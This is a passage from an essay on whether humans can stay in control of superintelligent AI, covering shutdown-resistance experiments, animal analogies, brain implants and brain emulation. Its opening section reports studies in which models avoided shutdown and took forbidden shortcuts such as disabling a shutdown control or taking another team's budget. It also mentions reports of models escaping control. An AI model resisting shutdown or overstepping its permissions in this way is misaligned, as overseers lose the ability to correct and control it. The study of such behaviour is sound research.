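Since 2025, researchers have tested real systems for this kind of behaviour. Thorstad examines the best-known test, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 0 and 2 per cent in two of the three, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions on how to comply ended the resistance in the three models it tested. Some of the models may therefore simply have given finishing the task priority over the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes differences between companies' models, which suggest that the behaviour comes from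 training choices rather than from language models as such.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found much less of it in a more realistic test. They gave ten models office-like computing tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Most versions of the tasks forbade the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Telling a model that the task was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that the shortcut was the only way to finish, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

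That last result is what Russell's argument predicts, since the models broke rules mainly when their goal required it. The low overall rate supports LeCun's view, because training seems to prevent most of this behaviour. But the tasks were short and the stakes were low, and a system that misbehaves in one run in twenty would be alarming in control of a power grid.

Researchers can also read too much into such tests. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists relied on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in the animals. Their warning applies less to the incidents that companies have since reported outside the laboratory, because these can be counted without deciding whether the model intended them. According to Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton,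 Li and Ng converge and diverge*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their models occasionally escaping their control.

### Apes did not design humans

The biggest difference between the two cases is that people choose an AI's training data, reward some of its behaviour, test it and can delete it, while apes did none of this to early humans. At the conference Buntz covers, Andrew Ng, former head of the research group Google Brain, objected to the idea of AI as "a separate species that could take over the world".

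LeCun draws the most confident conclusion from this. In the 2019 discussion, he expected AI to be much easier to control than people, because education and laws only influence people from outside, while an engineer can change a machine's objective directly. He still expects people to remain in charge of machines cleverer than themselves. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares scientists and their AI systems to a supervisor with doctoral students, and says "we will still be their boss". He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since students are supposed to become independent eventually. A university also backs the supervisor's authority, and even an exceptionally clever student can't usually outwit it.

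"Design" may be too strong a word for what engineers do. They reward behaviour they can observe, and the goals that result may differ from the ones they intended. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who had more children, yet humans invented contraception. Engineers have a great advantage over natural selection because they can look ahead and change course, but they have far less time.

The domestication of dogs is one good precedent for shaping another species on purpose. People turned wolves into animals that are mostly friendly and often obedient. But people were more intelligent than the wolves, had thousands of years, and could get rid of any animal that bit. With a superintelligence, people would have to shape something more capable than themselves and might not get many attempts.

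So the disanalogy removes the main reason to expect an AI to treat humans as humans have treated gorillas, but it doesn't show that people will succeed in choosing something better. The differences between companies' models fit both points, since they suggest that training matters and that some companies do it worse than others.

### Conitzer's ants

Even if engineers succeed in building a superintelligence that faithfully does what people ask, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that people would know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them. These humans have to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than look after them as a kind entomologist would.

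In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never study anything, so when a disease arrives they don't know what to do, and the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They set up enormous anteater farms so that they have anteaters to release beside the ants and kill.

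The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent this sort of thing. In the first, humans are allowed to study in their spare time but can act only in the usual ways, so they identify a deadly fungus and then go back to building bridges. In the second, they are allowed only to give information, but they can't explain infection to an ant. In the third, they are allowed to do only things an ant would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide, and many colonies still die.

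The last two give the humans much more freedom. In one, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so humans spread through the galaxy to protect a single planet, while the ants never leave that planet. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to put some ants on spaceships that travel near the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

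The memoirs show a trade-off in writing the instructions. Limiting the humans to actions that ants can recognise rules out the fungicide, but allowing the fungicide requires the ants to trust human judgement about what is good for ants. The ants' problem is worse than that of King Midas, who could have foreseen his mistake, because they could not have imagined an anteater farm and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

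Conitzer concedes that AI, unlike humans, is "of our own creation", but this matters little to his argument, which assumes that alignment worked. The size of the gap between humans and AI matters a great deal. Unlike ants, people can ask questions, understand at least part of an answer and refuse, and the mathematics of 2026 suggests that they can catch up on a lot with help. Conitzer isn't convinced that humans can understand everything important, because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Even so, they use it to build lasers, so people can sometimes make sensible decisions about things they don't grasp intuitively.

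He also excludes cyborgs and other enhanced humans from the thought experiment. This exclusion matters a lot because enhancement might give the people who write the instructions better concepts to use. Some of the outcomes he rejects may be acceptable. Ants with human bodyguards but no fungicide are still safer than ants with neither. People might settle for an AI that does less than it could, as long as nobody else builds a less limited one.

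### What happened to gorillas and horses

People have treated animals very differently even when the gap in intelligence was the same:

| Animals | Earlier number | Later number | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes | About 250 (1981) | 604 (2016) | Concern, helped by tourism |
| Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo | About 16,900 (mid-1990s) | About 3,800 (2015) | Hunting, much of it around mines |
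| Horses and mules on US farms | About 26 million (1915) | About 3 million (1960) | Engines took over their work |

A later survey put the number of Grauer's gorillas at about 6,800, which is still a fall of more than half. There are far more western lowland gorillas, roughly 360,000, but Strindberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that they were declining by 2.7 per cent a year because of hunting, Ebola and the loss of undisturbed forest. That is a loss of nearly 10,000 gorillas a year, about nine times the number of mountain gorillas in the world.

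Mountain gorillas are no cleverer than other great apes, so intelligence can't explain why they recovered. Robbins and colleagues (2011) found that groups of mountain gorillas with daily guards and vets grew by about 4 per cent a year, while groups with only ordinary protection shrank slightly. People protected the gorillas mainly because they cared about them, although it helps that tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 to spend an hour with them. The recovery is limited because the gorillas live in small parks, with farms right up to the boundaries that people set.

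According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun thinks that kind of concern in people comes from the instinct evolution gave animals to look after their young, which extends to helpless or cute creatures of other species. An AI has no young, so any such concern would have to come from training, which includes text by people who love gorillas and by people who eat them.

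The number of humans also matters, because among billions of people there will be some who care about any given animal, with few exceptions. Most people have never done anything for gorillas, but a small minority was enough to save the mountain gorillas because nobody stopped them. If the world's most powerful minds were all copies of one model, there might be no such minority among them.

The comparison with American farm horses applies to people if machines learn to do everything people do at a lower cost. Unlike horses, however, people who own machines or can vote to tax them could live well without working, as long as the machines and their owners continue to respect property and law. The number of horses also recovered somewhat, to about seven million by 2017, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

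Competition for land is the cause that carries over most easily to humans, because it doesn't depend on how the stronger party feels about the weaker one. Miners and farmers moved into gorilla habitat to make a living. Growing feed for horses and mules once took about a quarter of America's harvested cropland, and tractors let farmers use that land for something else. A superintelligence with large-scale goals would need land and energy. People use a lot of both, and it would need a reason to leave them their share.

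### Pets, partners and mothers

Of the animals compared here, pets are probably the happiest. Butler expected machines to keep people much as people keep dogs. A well-loved dog has food, company and a vet, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. Breeders who were fond of pugs still gave them such flat faces that many of them struggle to breathe. People are also selective about which animals they care for, and many who love their dogs eat pigs.

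Comfort may be bad for the people who receive it. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, starts from Russell's worry that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" and forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they would lose something more basic, the ability to care about anything. People learn to care by committing themselves to projects, making promises and repairing what goes wrong, and a machine that settles everything for them removes the chances to practise. The criticism also fits pets well, though he isn't writing about them. It is less persuasive about people who have always had plenty of leisure, since many of them found things to care about.

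A partnership would leave people with more to do. Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species mutualism, as with Licklider's fig tree and wasp. LeCun hopes for something similar. In The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects AI to live in symbiosis with humans and take its goals from them. Mutualism doesn't depend on kindness, but it lasts only while each side needs the other. LeCun's partnership would last only if AI kept needing people to supply its goals, and it would need them for that only because engineers had built it that way. The safety would therefore come from the engineering, and calling the relationship symbiosis adds little.

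Hinton proposed a third relationship at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He rejected keeping AI submissive, because he thought machines much smarter than people would find ways around any control. Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" instead. The only case he knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing" was a mother and her baby. He later told Zhao (2025) that evolution had put enormous effort into this, so that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. He also gave "you can't fire your mother" as a reason for preferring AI mothers to AI assistants (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

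The comparison improves on gorillas and ants in one respect, because it shows that a cleverer party can put a weaker one first. It also avoids Conitzer's problem, in a way, since babies don't write instructions. But a baby controls very little. It can get fed at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. A mother decides what is good for her child, much as Conitzer's Council does for the ants, and people who accepted this arrangement would give up control in the hope of being loved. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected at the same conference that people should never give up their dignity or agency. Children also grow up, and Rousse, following the psychologist Alison Gopnik, describes good care as helping them become independent. It isn't clear what independence from a superintelligence would be.

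Real mothers are less dependable than the proposal suggests. Scientific American's *Our nature is nurture*, on the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's work, describes how a hunter-gatherer mother who gets too little support may abandon or kill her newborn. Human mothers' care depends more on circumstances than that of other apes. A review in the London Review of Books explains part of the reason with the biologist William Hamilton's rule that animals should help relatives when the benefit, discounted by how distantly they are related, exceeds what the helper loses. A child shares half its mother's genes, so by this rule she should help when the child gains more than twice what she loses. An AI shares no genes with anybody, so by this rule it has no reason to help. This doesn't refute Hinton, since adoptive parents love their children and engineers can reward whatever they like, but engineers would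 have to create the motive to help that evolution produced through shared genes.

Hinton said in November 2025 that work on the idea had not really begun. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried it in a tiny simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network which actions would harm them, and then leaves. The child also has its own task, whose reward can grow without limit. Balogh found that making harmful actions less attractive isn't enough. If the child values a harmful action at a hundredth of its reward, it will still choose that action when the reward is more than a hundred times that of the alternative. An outright veto rules out the action however large the reward, and networks with a protected veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

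The veto worked because the child's learning couldn't alter it. Hinton goes further and expects that most AI mothers could remove their maternal instinct but wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want people to die. Balogh has no general result on whether the child network would choose to keep its veto. The example of human mothers can't settle this either, because none has ever been able to rewrite her own instincts.

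## From 2021: what brain implants can do

The closest people have come to merging with machines is an implant that lets someone who can't move or speak use a computer. According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*, the first device to decode speech from the brain of a person who could no longer talk appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words. The best devices now have a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

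### How an implant moves a cursor

An accident at a lake in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down. For eight years he used a tablet with a stick held in his mouth, which a carer had to put in place. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Ashlee Vance, who profiled him for *LIFE* magazine, writes that he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg.

Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes the operation. Doctors first scanned Arbaugh's brain to find the part of the motor cortex that becomes active when he tries to move his hand. A surgeon opened the skull there, and a robot inserted 64 flexible threads, each thinner than a hair, with 1,024 electrodes in total. Neuralink built the robot because threads that fine are impractical to handle. The surgeon then closed the scalp over the device, and Arbaugh went home the next day.

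His intention to move reaches the screen in four steps:

1. Neurons fire brief electrical pulses, and each electrode picks up the pulses from neurons close to it.
2. The implant processes these signals and sends them wirelessly to a computer.
3. A program called a decoder converts the signals into a direction and a speed.
4. The cursor moves, and Arbaugh watches it and adjusts.

The decoder has to learn the third step from the user's brain. Typically he tries to follow a target on the screen, and the program matches the signals to the movement he intends at each moment. In the simplest kind of decoder, every electrode gets a weight. Suppose electrodes A and B each pick up 20 pulses a second when he is at rest, and A's rate rises when he tries to move right, while B's rises when he tries to move left. The decoder could then set the cursor's speed to the right at 2 × (A − 20) − 2 × (B − 20).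 If A rises to 30 and B falls to 15, the speed is 30.

This process doesn't require anyone to know how a brain represents a chess move. Arbaugh plays a lot of chess, but he chooses the moves himself, and the decoder only works out where he wants the cursor to go. The electrodes are in his brain, but any AI he uses runs on a computer, and he reads its answers on a screen. Vance's description is therefore misleading when he writes that while other people talk to AI through chat windows, Arbaugh "would have it fused right into his brain".

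Researchers measure cursor control with a grid of squares, one of which lights up as the target. The usual formula is

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds,

where *N* is the number of squares. Neuralink's next *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first session, a record for a brain implant, and later 8.0. Neuralink's engineers get about 10 with a mouse. Between those two results, some of the threads slipped out of his brain and his score fell to about 2. The engineers recovered the loss by improving the software, although Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80 to 85 per cent of his electrodes had stopped working. For the second patient, surgeons reduced the movement of the brain and the gap beneath the implant, and Neuralink's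 update on that patient reports no slipping. About 400 of his 1,024 electrodes were giving signals. By January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), users had passed 10 bits per second, and one method let them type 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

These scores measure how quickly a user reaches targets chosen by the computer, and are easy to mistake for communication speeds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for almost 10 bits, so 8 bits per second means about 49 correct clicks a minute. People who type by pointing at an on-screen keyboard with an implant usually manage no more than about 40 correct characters a minute, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. At roughly one bit of information per English letter, that is less than one bit per second.

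### How attempted speech becomes text

Speech is faster. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, can no longer speak clearly, but he has electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speaking. *A Lost Voice Regained* explains how his system turned his attempts to speak into sentences in 2024. A neural network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting. The system then generates the 100 sentences most likely to match those sounds and ranks them, partly by the probability a large language model assigns to each. A synthetic voice trained on old recordings of him, such as podcasts, reads the top-ranked sentence aloud.

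The language model can outweigh the brain signals. Suppose the signals fit "I want to see my fun" slightly better than "I want to see my son", by 60 to 40. If the language model gives the second sentence 50 times the probability of the first, the combined odds for the second are about 33 to 1. Such corrections are usually right, but when the system makes a mistake, the result is likely to be a sensible sentence that the person didn't mean. Someone who can't speak may have trouble explaining that, so Harrell's system lets him rate each sentence and correct it with a cursor.

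The main results since 2023 are:

| Participant | Published | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with ALS, Stanford | 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words |
| Woman paralysed by a stroke, University of California, San Francisco | 2023 | 78 | About 25% of words |
| Harrell, University of California, Davis | 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% of words |
| Harrell, using the system at home | 2026 | 56 on average | Under 1% of words in tests |
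| One participant in Neuralink's VOICE study | 2026 | 75 | 5.8% of words |

*Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neuro, fairly describes the first of these as approaching the speed of conversation. But a listener can easily lose the meaning when every fourth word is wrong, so the fall in errors since then has mattered more than speed.

Harrell's results at home are the most impressive because he depends on the system every day. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months, for conversations, video calls, email and messages. Researchers set it up for the first 280 days, and then his caregivers took over. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline figure from tests in which he had to say words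 shown on a screen. In daily life he rated 79 per cent of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, and he was able to fix another 13 per cent. About one sentence in twelve failed.

Neuralink announced its result in October 2026, and the participant reached 75 words a minute in his first week. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the study will include about six people and will mainly measure harm from the device or the surgery over a year. 江流川 points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) that the company hasn't said whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was free to choose his words. A week is also too short to show whether the signals will last, as Harrell's have for nearly two years.

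### Imagined speech and Grok

Attempting to speak takes effort, and some patients would rather just think the words. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decoded imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary with up to 74 per cent accuracy, much worse than the results for attempted speech. Decoding inner speech also raises a privacy problem, since people think many things they wouldn't say. Kunz and colleagues tried switching the decoder on with an imagined password, and the system recognised the password more than 98 per cent of the time.

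In September 2026, Neuralink showed a participant using imagined speech to tell his partner "I love you". The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) names him as Kenneth Shock and says he started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) describes what seems to be the same video but names the speaker as Terry.

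In late October, Neuralink connected Kenneth, a participant who has had ALS for seven years, to Grok, the AI made by Musk's company. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes how he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and Grok takes over the computer and does it. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. He also phoned his wife for the first time in seven years, using a synthetic voice that the system fed directly into the call. Yeni Akit's *Yapmadıkları bir bu kalmıştı! İnsan beyni yapay zekaya bağlandı* (2026) adds that he could enter text into iPhone apps. Neuralink's engineers had spent 72 hours in his home building eight new features.

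A long task may take dozens of small steps with a cursor, but Kenneth can give it to an AI agent in one sentence, so he can get much more done with the same electrodes. The extra capability comes from the agent, and anyone who can talk gets it by saying the same sentence aloud. The demonstration was therefore a great improvement for Kenneth but wouldn't be for a healthy person. Although it connected a brain to a capable AI, Kenneth sent Grok only a short spoken-style command and received its work through his eyes and ears.

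### How many people have implants

Neuralink had 12 users in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters, and more than 30 by November 2026, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. About 120 patients in China have implants, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), which counts only those who have had a device for over a month and still have it. Synchron, an American company that threads its electrodes through blood vessels, had reported ten patients a year earlier. The total is at least 160 people, plus those in university trials such as Harrell's.

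In March 2026 China's regulator approved an implant for sale, which 科技区角 calls the first such approval in the world. The implant reads brain signals to control an air-powered glove that lets people with spinal injuries in the neck grip things. Doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November. In the same month, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, and Neuralink's implant remains experimental.

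These are small numbers for a technology that is supposed to let humanity keep up with AI, though they are growing quickly. All the devices are for patients. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancement once it has shown consistent safety in patients.

### Sensation, memory and intelligence

Sending signals into the brain is harder than reading them, but it works for simple sensations. In a 2022 overview for Nautilus, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz describes a paralysed man in Pittsburgh who controlled a robotic arm with his thoughts. When sensors in the robotic hand touched something, electrodes in his brain made him feel it, which substantially improved his control. The touch implant that Chandrasekaran and colleagues built in 2026 works on the same principle, but with its user's own hand instead of a robotic one.

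Neuralink wants to do something similar for sight with Blindsight, a planned implant that would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. Neurotech Reports describes a new chip for it with 1,680 channels. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres, so the first pictures are likely to be crude. In October 2026, Priyadarshini (2026) reported Musk's ambitions for treating both paralysis and blindness in *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis*.

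Implants have come closest to improving thought by improving memory. Researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California stimulated the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. Perkowitz reports that their short- and long-term memory improved by 36 per cent on average. That is a large effect, but the electrodes helped patients retain what they had just learned and didn't supply any facts.

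Devices worn outside the skull have improved healthy people's performance on some narrow tasks, such as tracking several moving objects or spotting a threat in a video. Perkowitz found the results for decision-making unimpressive, because signals read through the skull are too noisy unless researchers average them across many measurements or several people.

No device has raised a healthy person's general intelligence. To show that one had, researchers would need to find better performance across many kinds of reasoning, including on problems the person hadn't practised. A better score on one memory task wouldn't be enough. No implant has given anyone a new language or a new skill in mathematics. The implants that work best restore an ability that healthy people already have.

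### Whether faster output would help

Musk's case for implants assumes that people think faster than they can type or speak. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tested a similar idea in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2025 review in *Neuron*. They estimated how fast people express information in many activities, counting only what an observer couldn't have predicted. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, which is about 10 bits per second. Other activities had surprisingly similar rates, even though they use different muscles.

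Their most telling example is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so identifying one of them takes log₂(4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>), or about 65 bits. A champion took in the arrangement in roughly 5.5 seconds, which is just under 12 bits per second. His fingers couldn't have been slowing him down, because he hadn't started turning the cube.

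Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses send the brain about a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of this information before acting. If they are right, Musk is right that human output is slow but wrong about the cause. They predicted that his brain would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through a Neuralink device, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

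Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More than 10 Bits per Second* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025) that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body, such as keeping balance and correcting a reach while the arm is moving. This is a good objection to a claim about the whole brain. It supports Musk much less, because his argument is about telling an AI what we want, and we don't use processes like balance to do that.

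The number also depends on how much of a message someone counts as predictable. Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, found that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second. The researchers predicted each syllable only from the one before it, and a longer context would make speech more predictable and lower the figure. Even 39 bits per second would be only about four times Zheng and Meister's estimate, while Musk was hoping for a thousandfold or millionfold increase.

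Implant results don't yet show whether thought is the bottleneck. By the same count, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second, and ordinary conversation is about twice as fast. Neuralink's best cursor users are roughly level with people using a mouse. We would expect these results if thought is the bottleneck, but also if the implants haven't caught up with healthy hands and voices. To tell these explanations apart, we would need an implant that lets someone express themselves several times faster than a fluent speaker can.

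An implant might also detect things that people never put into words. A person who reads an AI's plan may feel uneasy about it long before they can say why, and detecting that unease would provide useful information without making the person think any faster. Zheng and Meister measured what people do, so their estimate can't rule this out. But none of the speech and cursor implants is designed to do this, and unease may carry only a few bits of information.

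### Screens and cyborg horses

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in the web companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that screens already pump the internet into people's heads. The visual cortex is good at taking in words, so an implant would have to do more than deliver data to beat reading. It would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are a long way from understanding the "data format" in which the brain stores them.

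This matches the results so far. Researchers can train a decoder for hand movements on a person's attempts to move, but nobody has an equivalent set of examples for writing knowledge into a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if researchers began to work out the brain's format, AI developers might use the partial discovery before biologists could complete it. Bostrom had the same worry about brain emulation.

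They think output has a similar problem, since it is hard to do better than a keyboard and mouse. Even a person who could control ten computers at once would be competing with an AI that controlled a million and worked ten thousand times faster. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses. In principle, somebody could build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. But even if engineers had started on it twenty years before the first mass-market car, it wouldn't have been ready before the car or at about the same time.

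The comparison is persuasive about timing because a horse is much harder to modify than a car is to build. Kitamura assumes that AI ability grows exponentially, while an interface can raise what a person can properly consent to only up to a fixed ceiling. In a version of this model where the ceiling is *m* times the ability of an ordinary brain and AI ability doubles every *T* years, the interface delays the moment when AI overtakes a person by *T* × log₂ *m* years. With a doubling time of one year, an implant that made someone ten times as able would delay it by 3.3 years, and one that made them a hundred times as able would delay it by 6.6. The model treats ability as a single quantity, which is dubious, but any steady exponential growth will overtake a fixed multiple fairly soon.

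### What the newer companies propose

Altman's company Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. At its launch in January 2026, it proposed connecting to neurons with molecules and carrying information in and out with ultrasound, which can reach deep into tissue. It wants to increase by several orders of magnitude both the amount of information carried and the share of the brain covered. Co-founder Mikhail Shapiro has developed gas-filled protein structures that show up on ultrasound, so the idea has some basis in laboratory work.

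Researchers would still have to get the molecules safely into the right human brain cells, and the molecules would have to signal activity quickly enough to be useful. Ultrasound can already detect brain activity through changes in blood flow, but those changes lag behind the neurons by a second or more, and the skull distorts the signal. Nobody has shown this kind of molecular connection carrying speech, or even controlling a cursor, in a person.

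Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, still has to show that inhaled particles reach the parts of the brain where they are needed, stay there long enough without doing harm, and let coils outside the head pick out useful signals.

Paradromics' device is much closer to existing implants. The company's *Think Fast* reports a rate of over 200 bits per second, more than 20 times the first results from implants like Neuralink's. Paradromics got this figure by playing sequences of tones to sheep and working out from their auditory cortex which tones they had heard. This shows that the electrodes can carry a lot of information, but not that a person could produce 200 bits per second on purpose. In Zheng and Meister's account, hearing belongs to the part of the brain that was always fast.

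## From 2023: slower routes to smarter humans, and proposals to delay AI for them

No implant has raised a healthy person's general intelligence, so people who want smarter humans before superintelligence have to consider slower methods. Two of the main methods are copying a human brain into a computer and choosing embryos with favourable genes. Both have advanced since 2023, but each would probably take another two decades or more to produce a mind that could help. Some writers therefore want governments to stop AI development while people catch up.

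### Which brains researchers have mapped

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of what its neurons do, and a computer model that combines the two. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress on all three in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

Mapping has gone furthest. Technicians cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers published the first complete map in 1986, for a worm with about 300 neurons. In 2024 they finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest map so far, which covers a male fly's brain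 and nerve cord and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs, so researchers also have to record neurons in living animals, which is much harder. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings of the worm capture about half of its neurons, and only if it can't move. When it crawls, its head swings too fast for the software to follow, and the share falls below a third. A larval zebrafish is easier to record because it is transparent. One team recorded 70,000 neurons in a single fish while it performed tasks, then sliced and scanned the same brain. But nobody has recorded every pulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

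### What the models reproduce

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of the whole fly brain, with a very simple formula for each neuron. They fed a sugar signal into its taste neurons and let the activity spread through the wiring. The resulting pattern matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the test, and that the model couldn't fly or learn.

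In the same year, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The team worked out the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single neurons, so the simulation wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. Each simulated neuron also had only about 600 connections, five to ten times fewer than a real one has.

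In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems seemed to have gone much further. Its head, Michael Andregg, announced that "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw a video of a virtual fly walking around, grooming itself and looking for banana. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains how it worked:

1. Something happens to the virtual fly, such as dust landing on its antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
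2. The model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few neurons that Eon picked by hand and turns their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom".
4. A separate model of the body, which other researchers had already trained to walk and groom, carries out the command.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, but Eon's fly had none of these neurons. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that with a body model like this, even random signals can produce movement that looks like a fly's behaviour.

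The foundation wants researchers to compare the insides of a model and a real brain. They could check, for example, whether the neurons that track which way the fly is facing behave as they should, and whether the model has a particular fly's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the same point with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or know that it didn't.

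Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse has 70 million neurons, and nobody has a complete map of their wiring.

### What a human emulation would cost

The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. In 2023 Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* set out a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons gives its estimates as $200–300 million for the images, $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing, and up to 17 years of work. He now thinks about $100 million and five years might be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which makes the connections visible under ordinary light microscopes, and can give each neuron its own colour. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, cuts the human correction work about 80-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate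 for correction to roughly $90–260 million.

Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. The human emulation could cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) similarly puts a fly or zebrafish emulation three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists co-authored the 2025 review, so this isn't independent confirmation.

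The first human emulation might also be disappointing. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so it would be a generic human rather than a copy of anyone. It might not be able to learn either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that most models keep the connections between neurons fixed. An emulation like that might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it would be a poor research assistant. To fix this, researchers would need to know how connections change over hours and days, which they can't watch in a living brain because scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it.

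### What embryo selection would add

Embryo selection is much closer to practical use. Fertility treatment often produces several embryos, and clinics can already test a few cells from each for inherited diseases. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked what would happen if parents used such tests to choose the embryo with the best genes for intelligence.

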